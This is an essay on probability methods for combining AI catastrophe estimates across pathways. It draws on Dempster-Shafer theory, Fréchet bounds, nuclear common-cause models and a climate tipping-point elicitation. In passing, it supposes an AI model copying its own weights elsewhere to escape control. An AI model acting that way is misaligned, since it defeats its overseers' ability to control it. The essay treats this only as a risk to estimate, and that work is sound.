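The question has two parts, and the second is easy to forget. The analyst first asks how strong the evidence is that there will be no catastrophe. The answer, 0.52, fixes only the upper end of the total. For the lower end, she asks how strong the evidence is that "no catastrophe" is false, and the answer is 0.08. These amount to Lohn's two questions applied to catastrophe by any pathway, and the answers give the triplet [0.08, 0.52, 0.40]. She should ask somebody who has seen the general evidence, who may not be on either pathway team.

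*AI Survival Stories* estimates the probability that AI destroys humanity without dividing it among pathways such as military weapons, an engineered virus or gradual economic disempowerment. It multiplies the chances that each of four ways of surviving fails. An "alignment fan", for example, gives the four ways chances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, so the probability of destruction is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%. This could be written as masses of 0.216 on the set of all pathways and 0.784 on "none". Belief in destruction would then be 0.216, but belief in each pathway would be zero, and so would the sum over pathways.

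The 0.216 may not really support destruction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to Dung, agree that their figure is in principle an upper bound, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their approach to predicting whether a friend will come to a party from the usual reasons for staying away, which works well even though the list is incomplete. Someone who finds this convincing can leave the 0.216 on the set of pathways. A more cautious analyst would move it to the whole frame, and belief in destruction would drop to zero. Her survival stories would then answer only the first part of the question. To answer the second, she needs evidence that a catastrophe will happen, and a shortage of known ways to avoid one may not be enough.

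### Three or more pathways

With more pathways, the question about "none" still recovers the total, but not the support for groups of pathways. Add an outcome C, "other pathway first", and compare two sets of masses:

| Set | A and B share evidence | A and C share evidence |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| {B} | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| {C} | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| {A, B} | 0.05 | 0 |
| {A, C} | 0 | 0.05 |
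| {C, none} | 0.05 | 0 |
| {B, none} | 0 | 0.05 |
| {none} | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Whole frame | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Both columns give the same interval for each individual outcome: 0.01 to 0.40 for A, 0.02 to 0.41 for B, 0.01 to 0.40 for C and 0.52 to 0.91 for "none". They also give the same interval, 0.09 to 0.48, for a catastrophe of any kind. But the interval for "A or B" is 0.08 to 0.42 if A and B share the evidence, and 0.03 to 0.47 if A and C share it. The narrowest interval the analyst can give for "A or B" from the intervals for individual outcomes alone is 0.03 to 0.47, which covers both cases.

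That matters to anyone responsible for only some of the pathways. An office that protects model weights (the files that make up a trained model) is concerned with both A and B, because stolen weights can help an attacker and a model that copies its own weights elsewhere has escaped control. The analyst should ask directly about the evidence for and against "A or B" for that office.

She can't ask about every group, because ten pathways form 1,012 groups that contain at least two of them but not all ten. Pichon gives a formula that recovers every mass from the beliefs in all possible unions. The upper values for single outcomes are enough to recover them only in special cases, such as when the sets that carry mass are nested. In practice, she can ask about the groups that somebody could act on and accept loose bounds for the rest.

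### Who assigns the shared mass?

A sceptic could object that the 0.05 is arbitrary. In *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003) review five ways to obtain such masses. An analyst can assume a distribution, build a model from quantities that are easier to estimate, update a whole class of prior distributions, work from known constraints or collect measurements. There are no measurements of AI catastrophes, so a shared mass will probably come from a model or from somebody's judgement of an argument.

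The simplest model treats the argument as unreliable testimony. If the argument concludes "A or B" and the analyst gives it a 5% chance of being sound, the analyst assigns a mass of 0.05 to {A, B} and 0.95 to the whole frame. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* calls this kind of belief function a natural model of unreliable testimony. The analyst then combines the belief function with the other evidence.

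However, mass belongs on {A, B} only if the evidence rules out "none", and evidence of a general weakness seldom does that. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a widening capability-control gap doesn't by itself establish inadequate control or catastrophe, and that it supplies no probability of an existential outcome. They add that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole pathway. An audit that finds poor oversight may only weaken the case for safety. If it moves 0.10 from "none" to the whole frame, the interval for the total widens from [0.08, 0.48] to [0.08, 0.58]. Moving mass to the whole frame is probably the right treatment for most evidence of general weakness, so the shared mass that the evidence justifies will often be small.

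How an analyst encodes a model's rules can also change the result. Suppose she has support of 0.1 for "oversight is weak" and 0.3 for "oversight is strong", and holds the rule "if oversight is weak, a catastrophe follows" with certainty 0.5. That puts 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 on {A, B}. The rule doesn't cover strong oversight. If she encodes it as "a catastrophe happens exactly when oversight is weak", she also puts 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on "none", although she never claimed that strong oversight guarantees safety. Both versions fit her rule when oversight is weak. *Hierarchical Evidence and Belief Functions* shows by example that different belief functions can fit the same rules, and that representing the rules differently can lead to different beliefs. She should write down what she thinks happens when the condition is false.

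There is also little experience with assigning mass shared between pathways. Lohn's triplets cover one risk at a time and don't include shared mass. The analyst could have two people assign the shared masses independently from the same list of evidence to see how closely they agree.

### Would a precise model do the same job?

A modeller could include the 0.05 in the total without belief functions. In an ordinary probability model, she could make weak oversight a common cause of both pathways, give it a 5% chance of producing a catastrophe, and divide that 5% between A and B. The total would include the full 5% however she divided it. If only the total matters, this handles the shared evidence as well as belief functions do.

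But the model needs a value for s, the share that goes to A, and the evidence doesn't provide one. The model also has to divide the 0.40 on the whole frame, which does change the total. Pearl describes each distribution that fits the masses as one such division, so running the model with all of them gives exactly the same intervals. For fixed evidence, the belief function therefore contains no more information than a family of precise models, but it does show readers which part of the evidence nobody has divided.

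The division matters once someone acts on one pathway. Suppose a new defence blocks every attack, and the 0.02 on B moves to "none". If the general weakness would then lead to loss of control instead, the 0.05 moves to A, and belief in a catastrophe falls from 0.08 to 0.06. If nobody knows whether it would, the 0.05 moves to {A, none}, and belief falls to 0.01. A modeller using a precise model with s = 0.5 might delete B's half of the 0.05 and get 0.035, but that half disappears only because the modeller chose that split. A modeller who keeps the mass on the pair has to ask what the weakness would do once one pathway is closed.

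Some experts can't divide the shared evidence but can rank the pathways. If an expert also judges that A is at least as probable as B, A must account for at least half of any total. A's lower value rises from 0.01 to 0.04, half of 0.08, and B's upper value falls from 0.47 to 0.24, half of 0.48. That is a large gain from one comparison, but the new intervals don't preserve the ranking, because they allow A to have a probability of 0.04 and B 0.24.

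Walley illustrates this with a football match in which a win is at least as probable as a draw, and a draw at least as probable as a loss. Lower and upper probabilities lose part of this ranking, so an analyst whose experts mostly give rankings should work directly with the set of distributions, which preserves it. If the ranking concerns only the shared evidence, masses can express it: she can put 0.025 on A and leave 0.025 on {A, B}, which gives A at least half of the 0.05.

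### The cost of working with many sets

*Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* notes that, for n outcomes, a belief function needs up to 2ⁿ − 2 values, while a list of intervals needs only 2n. Ten pathways plus "none" make 11 outcomes, so a belief function needs up to 2,046 values and a list of intervals needs 22. Combining two such belief functions by Dempster's rule could take more than four million multiplications. A computer can do this easily, but asking an expert for up to 2,046 values is impractical.

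An expert doesn't need to assign a mass to every set individually, because most sets will have no evidence behind them. The example with two pathways used five masses, and a belief function with only a few sets takes little work to state and combine. The analyst can start with a mass of zero on every set and require a written reason for each exception. For most problems, the exceptions might be the single outcomes, two or three groups of pathways that share a known weakness, the set of all pathways and the whole frame.

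A stricter option is to arrange the outcomes in a tree. Researchers tried this in medical diagnosis in the 1980s, grouping four causes of one type of jaundice into two inside the liver and two outside it. Four causes form 15 non-empty sets, but the tree uses only seven. With ten pathways and "none", a tree has at most 21 sets. Any two sets in a tree are either nested or disjoint, so combining evidence by Dempster's rule never creates a set outside the tree. However, evidence against one pathway supports the set of all the other outcomes, which is not in the tree, so the analyst has to add those sets separately.

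Some weaknesses also cut across the tree. Poor security for model weights might affect A and B while a rushed deployment affects B and C, and no tree can hold both pairs. The analyst can keep {B, C} as an extra set or move its mass up to {A, B, C}. Moving mass to a larger set never raises a belief or lowers a plausibility, so every interval stays the same or gets wider. The bounds on the total don't change as long as the larger set leaves out "none". But she loses the support for {B, C} itself, so she should keep a pair separate if somebody could fix the weakness behind it.

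## Combining the pathways into one total

Most of the outcomes so far have been disjoint, because only one pathway can be the first to cause a catastrophe. But many experts will estimate the probability that their own pathway leads to catastrophe at any point in the period, whatever happens on the others. Two such catastrophes can both happen, so the total is

p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B).

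The experts' estimates supply the first two terms. The last term, the overlap, depends on how the pathways are correlated, which a team that studies only one of them is unlikely to know.

### Four formulas for "at least one"

If the pathways are disjoint, meaning no two can occur together, the total is the sum of their probabilities. If they are independent, the probability of escaping all of them is the product of the probabilities of escaping each one, and the total is one minus that product.

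Under non-negative dependence, pathways occur together at least as often as they would if they were independent. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of components with similar manufacturing and repair histories. More overlap lowers the total, so the independence formula gives an upper bound. The lower bound is the largest single probability, which the total equals if the other pathways lead to catastrophe only when the most probable one does.

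An analyst who doesn't know how the pathways depend on each other can still limit the total probability using the Fréchet bounds. The total is at least the largest single probability, because it includes every catastrophe through that pathway. It is at most the sum of the probabilities, because adding them counts any overlap more than once. According to Ferson and colleagues, Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no tighter bounds are possible without information about dependence.

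All four formulas also work with intervals. Suppose the estimates for four pathways are [0.005, 0.03], [0.01, 0.05], [0.01, 0.20] and [0, 0.05]:

| Dependence | Lowest total | Highest total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | Sum of lower values | Sum of upper values | 0.025 to 0.33 |
| Independent | 1 − product of (1 − lower value) | 1 − product of (1 − upper value) | 0.025 to 0.30 |
| Non-negative | Largest lower value | 1 − product of (1 − upper value) | 0.01 to 0.30 |
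| Unknown | Largest lower value | Sum of upper values, or 1 if that is smaller | 0.01 to 0.33 |

If the pathways are independent, the total is 1 − 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1 = 0.0248 at the lower end and 1 − 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.2997 at the upper end.

The choice of formula changes the lower end of the total by a factof 2.5 but the upper end by only three percentage points. Most of the total's width comes from the third pathway. If better evidence narrowed that pathway's interval to [0.01, 0.10], the highest total under unknown dependence would fall from 0.33 to 0.23. Proving that all four pathways are independent, with their current intervals, would lower it only from 0.33 to 0.30.

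An easy mistake is to put intervals into the independence formula for two pathways written as a + b − ab. Each probability appears twice, so interval arithmetic counts its uncertainty twice. For [0.01, 0.20] and [0.01, 0.05], this gives roughly [0.01, 0.25]. Ferson and colleagues recommend the equivalent 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which gives the correct [0.02, 0.24].

The other mistake is to check for non-negative dependence only in pairs. For example, two fair coin tosses define three events: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two match. Any two of these events are independent, and the independence formula gives 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% for at least one. The true probability is 100%, because if neither coin lands heads, they match. The formula is a ceiling if the analyst can list the pathways in some order in which escaping all the earlier ones never makes the next one more likely.

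The assumption of non-negative dependence may not hold for AI. Poor security or a sudden jump in capability could make several kinds of catastrophe more likely at once, but an early catastrophic attack might lead governments to halt AI development, which would make a later loss of control less likely. In the example, dropping the assumption raises the ceiling only from 0.30 to 0.33, so there is little reason to rely on it.

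### Which sums are safe

The lower values of the four pathways sum to 0.025. If the pathways are disjoint, this sum is a lower bound on the total probability, and evidence shared between pathways could make the true lower bound higher. If the pathways can overlap, the total could be as low as 0.01. An analyst who tells a minister that the risk is "at least 2.5%" may be claiming more than the evidence supports, even if every lower value is correct.

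The upper values sum to 0.33. This is an upper limit on the risk from the listed pathways, however those pathways depend on one another, because counting an overlap twice can only make the sum too high. It does not limit the total risk, which may include other pathways.

Point estimates add exactly only when the pathways are disjoint. Otherwise their sum exceeds the total. It does correctly answer another question, though, because under any dependence it equals the expected number of pathways that lead to catastrophe. This gives a simple way to correct it:

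total = sum ÷ average number of pathways that lead to catastrophe, given that at least one does.

If the estimates sum to 15%, and the analyst thinks that an average of 1.5 pathways would lead to catastrophe in worlds where at least one does, the total probability of catastrophe is 15% / 1.5 = 10%. The average is hard to estimate, but it must be between one and the number of pathways.

### When the overlap is too small to matter

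Ten independent risks of 1% sum to 10%, and the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%. The 0.4-point difference would change few decisions. Ten independent risks of 10% sum to 100%, which would mean certainty, but the probability that at least one occurs is only 65%.

For independent pathways, the sum overstates the total by at most half the square of the sum. A sum of 10% is at most 0.5 percentage points too high, and a sum of 33% is at most 5.4 percentage points too high. An analyst can therefore tell from the sum alone whether the overlap could matter.

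Engineers call this shortcut the rare-event approximation. They add the probabilities of a fault tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident, and ignore the overlaps. Collet (1996) found in *Some remarks on rare-event approximation* that this is accurate if all the basic events have low probabilities, and that the usual refinement, applying the independence formula to the cut sets, improves it only negligibly.

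Both methods can be noticeably wrong when the probabilities are higher. PTC's *Cut Set Summation*, a documentation page for fault-tree software, warns that the sum can exceed 1. PTC's *Application Example for FTA Calculation Methods* works through a case where the cut sets have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.06. Their sum is 0.21, the independence formula gives 0.196, and the exact answer is 0.186. The formula's result is still too high because cut sets that share a failure tend to occur together.

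Strong dependence can make the sum inaccurate even when the probabilities are low. If ten risks of 1% all come from one event that causes every catastrophe, the total risk is 1%, but the sum is 10%. Fault-tree analysts deal with this by listing the shared cause as a separate event. Someone adding up finished pathway estimates can do this only if the experts have said what their pathways have in common.

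### Five pathways with a common cause

Suppose there is a 10% chance that we live in a bad world, where safety methods don't work on advanced AI. In that world, each of five pathways has a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe. In the good world, each has a 0.1% chance. The pathways are independent within each world.

Each specialist correctly reports 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0509, and the five estimates sum to 0.25. The true total is

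0.1 × (1 − 0.5⁵) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.999⁵) = 0.101.

| | True probability | If all five were independent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one catastrophe | 0.101 | 0.230 |
| Two or more | 0.081 | 0.023 |
| All five | 0.003 | 0.0000003 |

The sum is two and a half times the true total, and the independence formula is almost as far off. But the probability of two or more catastrophes is 0.081, compared with 0.023 under independence. About four-fifths of the true total of 0.10 comes from worlds with several catastrophes, so someone who learned only that the total was 0.10 instead of 0.25 might feel more relieved than they should. An insurer with only enough money for one catastrophe could not cover the losses in those worlds.

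The five estimates alone give Fréchet bounds of 0.05 to 0.25 on the total. Estimating how much the pathways overlap can lower the upper bound. The analyst lists the pathways in any order and, from the sum of their estimates, subtracts the overlap between each pathway and the one before it. The result is still an upper bound because each subtraction removes only cases that the previous pathway already covers. In the example, any two pathways both lead to catastrophe with probability 0.025, so subtracting four overlaps lowers the upper bound from 0.25 to 0.15.

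Dependence can also arise between the estimates themselves. Ferson and Sentz, in *Dependence among probability boxes in fault trees*, distinguish dependence among events from dependence among the data sets that describe them, and point out that different assumptions at either level give different answers. The analyst described earlier has two models, one that gives an attack 4% and loss of control 1%, and another that gives the reverse. If the two catastrophes are now independent events within each model, the total is 1 − 0.96 × 0.99 = 4.96% in both. If she kept only the intervals, 1–4% for each pathway, the independence formula would give a total of 2.0–7.8%, because the intervals leave out the fact that one estimate is low whenever the other is high.

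### Asking for conditional estimates

Ferson and colleagues show that analysts who measure dependence by asking for any correlation between −1 and 1 can get impossible results. For two events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22, the correlation can only lie between −0.339 and 0.831. A correlation of −1 would imply that both occur with a probability of −0.124.

The range of possible correlations is narrower still for rare events. If an attack catastrophe has a probability of 10% and loss of control 5%, their correlation can't be lower than about −0.08 or higher than 0.69. Few experts would know these limits. The same correlation can also imply different overlaps in different models. In the example from Ferson and colleagues, a correlation of 0.2 gives an overlap of 0.101 under one definition and 0.0695 under another.

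The correlation between the sizes of two harms is even less informative, because many patterns of dependence can have the same correlation. Ferson (2007) notes in *Rough but ready tools for calculations under variability and uncertainty* that trying every correlation from −1 to 1 understates the uncertainty about a sum.

Analysts can more easily estimate the conditional probability of loss of control if no attack catastrophe happens. They then multiply this by p(not A), as before, and add p(A), the probability of an attack catastrophe.

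Engineers already do this in fault trees. PTC's *Quantitative Analysis* describes Shannon's expansion, which splits the probability of an accident according to whether a chosen event happens and repeats the split for other events. If the chosen event is one of the pathways, at least one pathway is certain to occur when that event happens, so the expansion reduces to the same calculation.

With more pathways, the analyst puts them in order and asks each expert for the probability that her pathway leads to catastrophe if none of those above it does. Writing c₁ to cₙ for the answers,

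total = 1 − (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − cₙ).

This formula is exact under any dependence because the conditional estimates already account for it, although it looks like the independence formula. In the common-cause example, the conditional estimates are 5.1%, 2.7%, 1.5%, 0.8% and 0.4%. They fall because each pathway that doesn't end in catastrophe makes it less likely that we live in the bad world. The formula gives the correct total of 10.1%, and a plain sum of these estimates gives only slightly more, 10.5%.

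The method works only if experts change their estimates. An expert who answers the conditional question with her usual 5.1% is in effect assuming independence, and if all five do this, the total returns to 23%. One check is to ask about two pathways in both orders, which should give the same total. Suppose the first order gives 4% for an attack and 5% for loss of control given no attack, for a total of 8.8%. If the reverse order gives 6% for loss of control and 3.5% for an attack given no loss of control, the total is 9.3%, so the experts should look at their answers again.

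Intervals go straight into the formula. With 1–4% for an attack and 2–5% for loss of control given no attack, the total is 3.0–8.8%.

The factor p(not A) matters little while p(A) is small. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's software normally ignores a similar factor, the probability that a safety system works, which is usually close to 1. In its handbook for assessing events at reactors, the commission advises analysts to ask for help if that probability drops below 0.95, since leaving it out may then significantly affect the result. By the same standard, an analyst should keep the factor for any AI pathway with a probability above 5%.

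### How nuclear analysts handle shared causes

Nuclear engineers first dealt with common causes inside a single reactor, where several pumps or generators back each other up. In the beta-factor model, the simplest in the NRC handbook, a fixed share of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables the whole group. The alpha-factor model, which the NRC uses, also allows for causes that disable only part of a group. Its alpha factors are the fractions of recorded failure events that involved exactly one component, exactly two, and so on.

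Take three backup generators, any one of which is enough. Each fails with probability 0.01, and suppose that 95% of failure events involve one generator, 3% involve two and 2% involve all three. Under independence, the probability of losing all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. The formula in the handbook gives

(0.95 × 0.01)³ + 1.5 × (0.95 × 0.01) × (0.03 × 0.01) + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.000205,

which is about 200 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the last term, the shared cause that disables all three.

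When an accident happens only if every backup fails, a shared cause of failure makes the accident more likely. But any one AI pathway is enough to cause a catastrophe, so a shared cause lowers the total probability of catastrophe if each pathway's own probability stays the same.

The beta-factor model can still help combine pathways. If ten pathways each have a probability of about 1%, and a fifth of that comes from a shared cause that triggers all ten, the total is 1 − 0.998 × 0.992¹⁰ = 7.9%. If the shared cause accounts for half, the total is 5.4%. An expert may find it easier to estimate this one share than the overlap between each of the 45 pairs of pathways.

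Nuclear analysts can base these shares on records of real failures, though recent years have added fewer of them. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 164 common-cause events at US plants from 1997 to 2001, but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. The shares vary with the cause. For one group of motor-driven pumps, the alpha factor for two failures at once is about 1.1% overall but 3.5% for environmental causes. AI analysts have no comparable record of catastrophes, so they can only try several shares and see how much the total changes.

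Engineers have less experience combining the risks of whole reactors into a total for a site. Traditional risk assessments cover one reactor at a time, and interest in assessing several at once grew after the Fukushima accident in 2011. In *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, Cooper and Kuritzky (2026) describe an NRC study of a site with two nearly identical reactors, two connected pools of spent fuel and a dry storage facility. They warn that adding the results for each source of radiation ignores dependence and overestimates the site's total, and they say the key is to estimate the overlaps.

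The study first looked for dependencies in eight categories. They included events that would shut down both reactors, shared equipment and water supplies, identical components, common staff and accidents that could spread from one unit to the other. The team then assigned a coupling factor, c, to each important combination of failures, to represent the chance that a shared cause would also affect the second reactor. For each combination, the frequency of core damage in both reactors is

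frequency for one reactor × share of triggering events that affect both × (c + q − cq),

where q is the probability of core damage once a triggering event has happened. The last bracket is the independence formula again. The second reactor can fail through the shared cause or by itself.

Suppose each reactor has 10 core damage events per million years, all from power cuts that affect both, and q is 0.001. With a coupling factor of 0.2, which the study used for most common-cause failures, both reactors are damaged together about twice per million years, so the frequency of damage to at least one is about 10 + 10 − 2 = 18 per million years. With a factor of 1, which the study used for some large component groups and for many earthquake failures, that frequency is 10 + 10 − 10 = 10.

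Cooper and Kuritzky call their generic coupling factors conservative, and they are for estimating the probability of a double accident. But a coupling factor that is too high overstates the overlap, so the total probability of at least one accident comes out too low. An analyst who borrows a conservative assumption about dependence needs to check which probability it avoids underestimating.

In a companion paper with the same title, Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to the fuel pools. Earthquakes, a shared cause, account for more than half the frequency of core damage in both reactors, and were the only important trigger that could affect both the reactors and the pools. With limited time and resources, the team analysed a single severe earthquake in detail. In one version, the two reactors together expose the surrounding population to 0.66 million person-rem of radiation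 and the pools add 1.70 million, for a total of 2.36 million. Harms within one scenario can be added even when the probabilities of the accidents cannot.

An AI risk analyst could start the same way, by listing events that would affect several pathways, such as the theft of a leading model's weights or a flaw in monitoring software that many developers use. The analyst could then study in detail the few that matter most.

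Adding up risks from unlike hazards is also difficult because the estimates may come from analyses that differ in scope and degree of caution. *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), covers such totals and how to communicate them. In the NRC study, the analysis of reactors during shutdown covered only internal events, so the earthquake scenario had to assume that both reactors were running. Cooper and colleagues also advise caution in comparing the multi-reactor results with the single-reactor results, because the single-reactor results include more kinds of triggering event.

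AI estimates are likely to be at least as uneven. If a biosecurity team reports a deliberately pessimistic 5% and a loss-of-control team reports a best guess of 2%, their sum of 7% is neither a best guess nor an upper bound. The analyst should ask each team for both a best guess and a pessimistic estimate, then total the two kinds separately.

### Independence in AI risk models

Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection, so the steps of an attack tend to become easier together.

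Dependence between the steps of a pathway affects its estimate before the pathways are added. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%. Now suppose each step has a 90% chance of success if the AI is highly capable and a 10% chance if it is not, and the two cases are equally likely. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but if the steps are independent within each case, the attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%.

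So the same assumption tends to make each pathway's estimate too low and the total too high. The errors may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size. In this example the pathway estimate is too low by a factor of five, and in the common-cause example the total is too high by a factor of a little over two.

Modelling dependence can require many extra estimates, because five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that describing the links can add new parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. Modelling a common cause often takes fewer numbers. For a ten-step attack, the analyst can use 21 numbers: the probability that the AI is highly capable, and each step's chance of success if it is and if it isn't.

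If she can't do even that, she can leave the dependence unknown. The Fréchet bounds are enough for the probability of "at least one" pathway, but a model that calculates the size of a loss needs a more general method. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, June 2026) describes one. The method divides the range of each uncertain input into slices of known probability. Each combination of slices forms a cell, and the model gives the smallest and largest loss possible in that cell. The unknown dependence determines how the probability is spread over the cells. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the spreads that make a loss above the chosen threshold least and most likely while keeping each slice's probability fixed.

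Dependence could matter for the two harms that cross the threshold only together. If each has a 10% chance of occurring, the probability of crossing the threshold is 1% if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 10% if their dependence is unknown.

Iskandar tests the method on a decision about how many imported animals to check for disease. If all the inputs are independent, the probability that the expected loss exceeds 3 million lies between 0 and 0.477. If nobody knows how the test's accuracy relates to infection rates and outbreak costs, the upper bound rises modestly, to 0.525. As with the four pathways, most of the interval's width comes from vague inputs rather than from dependence. Iskandar still argues that independence should count as a substantive assumption instead of a default.

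This work does not apply the method to AI catastrophes, and large models would be hard to compute with it. Twenty inputs with five slices each produce about 95 trillion cells. An analyst with ten pathways and a few shared causes has a much smaller problem and can usually calculate the bounds by hand.

### What each shortcut needs

The table assumes that the separate estimates are correct and that the list of pathways is complete.

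| Shortcut | What it needs | Direction of error otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Add point estimates | Disjoint pathways | Too high |
| Add lower values to get a floor | Disjoint pathways | Floor may be too high |
| Add upper values to get a ceiling | Nothing about dependence | Always a ceiling, but may be far above the true total |
| Rare-event approximation | Low probabilities and weak dependence | Too high |
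| Independence formula | Independent pathways | Too high if they tend to occur together, too low if they tend to exclude one another |
| Use the largest single estimate as the total | Other pathways lead to catastrophe only when the largest does | Too low |
| Add conditional estimates without scaling them | Low probabilities | Too high |
| Multiply the steps within a pathway | Independent steps, or conditional estimates for each step | Too low if the steps tend to succeed together |
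| Fréchet bounds | Nothing about dependence | None, but the interval may be wide |

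## A full-scale precedent: five climate tipping points

Climate scientists have tried most of these steps on real threats. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) asked experts for lower and upper probabilities of five events, then worked out bounds on the probability that at least one would happen. Each event involves crossing a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a small push, such as slightly more warming, sets off a large change in part of the climate system.

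### How the experts gave their bounds

Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 experts filled in an interactive questionnaire on a computer. It covered seven events, and experts chose the ones they knew about. The main results leave out two events that the experts found more speculative, a dieback of northern forests and a decline in the ocean's uptake of carbon. That is harmless for a lower bound, because "at least one of seven" is never less probable than "at least one of five". The five remaining events were:

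- a reorganisation of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries heat north, with the flow of deep water over the ridge between Greenland and Scotland falling by at least 80%;
- the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, leaving the island largely ice-free;
- the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, leaving an archipelago;
- the loss of at least half the Amazon rainforest to grassland, savannah or seasonal forest;
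- a shift of the Pacific towards lasting El Niño conditions.

The experts judged whether warming up to 2200 would trigger each event, meaning start it or make it inevitable. The event didn't have to finish by 2200, since an ice sheet can take far longer to melt. They answered separately for warming of less than 2 °C, 2–4 °C and more than 4 °C above the temperature in 2000. For the Amazon, they had to assume that people would cut down no more than 20% of the forest, so that their answers covered only the effect of climate change.

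Each expert first said whether the event was more likely to happen than not, then ruled out the verbal probability labels that did not fit her belief, and only then gave a lower and an upper bound on the probability. The program checked the answers for consistency, and the experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results. Lam and Majszak (2022) add in *Climate tipping points and expert judgment* that nobody pushed the experts towards a consensus. They also report that, to counter overconfidence, each expert had to imagine a colleague 20 years in the future judging her work.

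Experts could also decline to give a probability, and did so in 21% of responses. Nine of the 52 experts gave none at all, and between 10 and 16 of the other 43 answered on each event. Some declined because model results were inconclusive or the event was too far in the future. An analyst could record such a refusal as the interval from 0 to 1, since leaving it out may make a panel look better informed than it is.

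### What they found

A third of the intervals covered at least half the scale from 0 to 1, and the experts who knew most about an event were no more precise. Even so, under high warming most experts put the lower probability of every event above 0.1, and that of the Greenland and Amazon events above 0.5.

Kriegler and colleagues then averaged the bounds of the core experts on each event, and derived these bounds on the probability of triggering at least one:

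| Warming | Lower bounds of zero, across all events | At least one, lower bound with equal weights | At least one, lower bound with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 °C | 71% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2–4 °C | 33% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| More than 4 °C | 10% | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The upper bounds were useless. All of them were about 1, except for 0.86 under low warming with equal weights.

With open weights, each expert's weight can be anything from zero to twice an equal share, and the calculation uses the weights that give the lowest result. In effect, this averages the lower bounds of the more sceptical half of the panel. If four experts give 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, equal weights give 0.15 and open weights give 0. The 0.56 is therefore a strong result, because the weights were chosen to make it as small as possible. Kriegler and colleagues also calculated the total from many combinations of individual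 experts' answers, and at least 96% of the resulting intervals lay within the one from open weights.

They chose linear pooling because, of the rules they tried, it was the most robust against outliers. Logarithmic pooling would have handled the many zeros poorly.

The experts who took part may have been more worried than their colleagues, and just asking people about a catastrophe can lead them to give it some probability. Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that intervals reduce the second, because an expert can express concern with a high upper bound and doubt with a lower bound of zero. The many lower bounds of zero under low warming suggest that experts did use the intervals this way. A bias in who took part is harder to rule out, although the answers varied too much to come from a group that all thought alike.

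### From five events to "at least one"

The lower bound for "at least one" from the separate intervals alone would be the Fréchet bound, which is the largest of the five lower bounds. To improve on it, Kriegler and colleagues asked each expert whether learning that one event had been triggered would change her probability for another, and by what factor. Most respondents saw some effect in 12 of the 20 possible pairings, and in seven of those the majority expected the first event to make the second more likely. For example, the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet might multiply the probability of losing the Greenland ice sheet by between 1 and 2. A shutdown of the Atlantic circulation might cool the region and so cut the probability of losing the Greenland ice sheet to a tenth of its value.

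Such a factor can raise the lower bound on the probability that at least one event happens. Suppose event A has a probability of 0.2, event B has a probability of 0.3, and A comes first if both happen. With no information about dependence, the probability of at least one happening could be as low as 0.3. If A at most doubles the probability of B, then B has a probability of at most 0.6 given A. The probability of both happening is then at most 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the lower bound rises to 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.12 = 0.38.

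A vague estimate of the factor doesn't raise the lower bound. If A might multiply B's probability by 10, B could be certain given A, and the lower bound falls back to 0.3. Some of the experts' ranges reached 10.

The calculation for five events is more complicated, because any of them could come first and the experts had described causes and effects, not correlations. Kriegler and colleagues also asked for only one range of factors per pairing, to cover all three levels of warming. But a factor that is possible for a rare event may be impossible for a likely one. For example, multiplying a probability of 0.3 by ten would give a probability above 1.

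### Later criticism and revisions

Lam and Majszak argue that the imagined future colleague pushed experts towards caution, and so towards underestimating the risk. That fairly describes the lower bounds, but widening the intervals also raises the upper bounds, so the direction of the bias depends on which bound a reader uses. This kind of caution is welcome to a reader who wants a figure that the risk is very unlikely to be below.

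More generally, they argue that no protocol can remove values and subjective choices from expert judgement. Experts chose which tipping points to list as well as judging how likely each one was. Experts also build the climate models that inform their judgements, so agreement between the models and the judgements is weaker confirmation than it looks.

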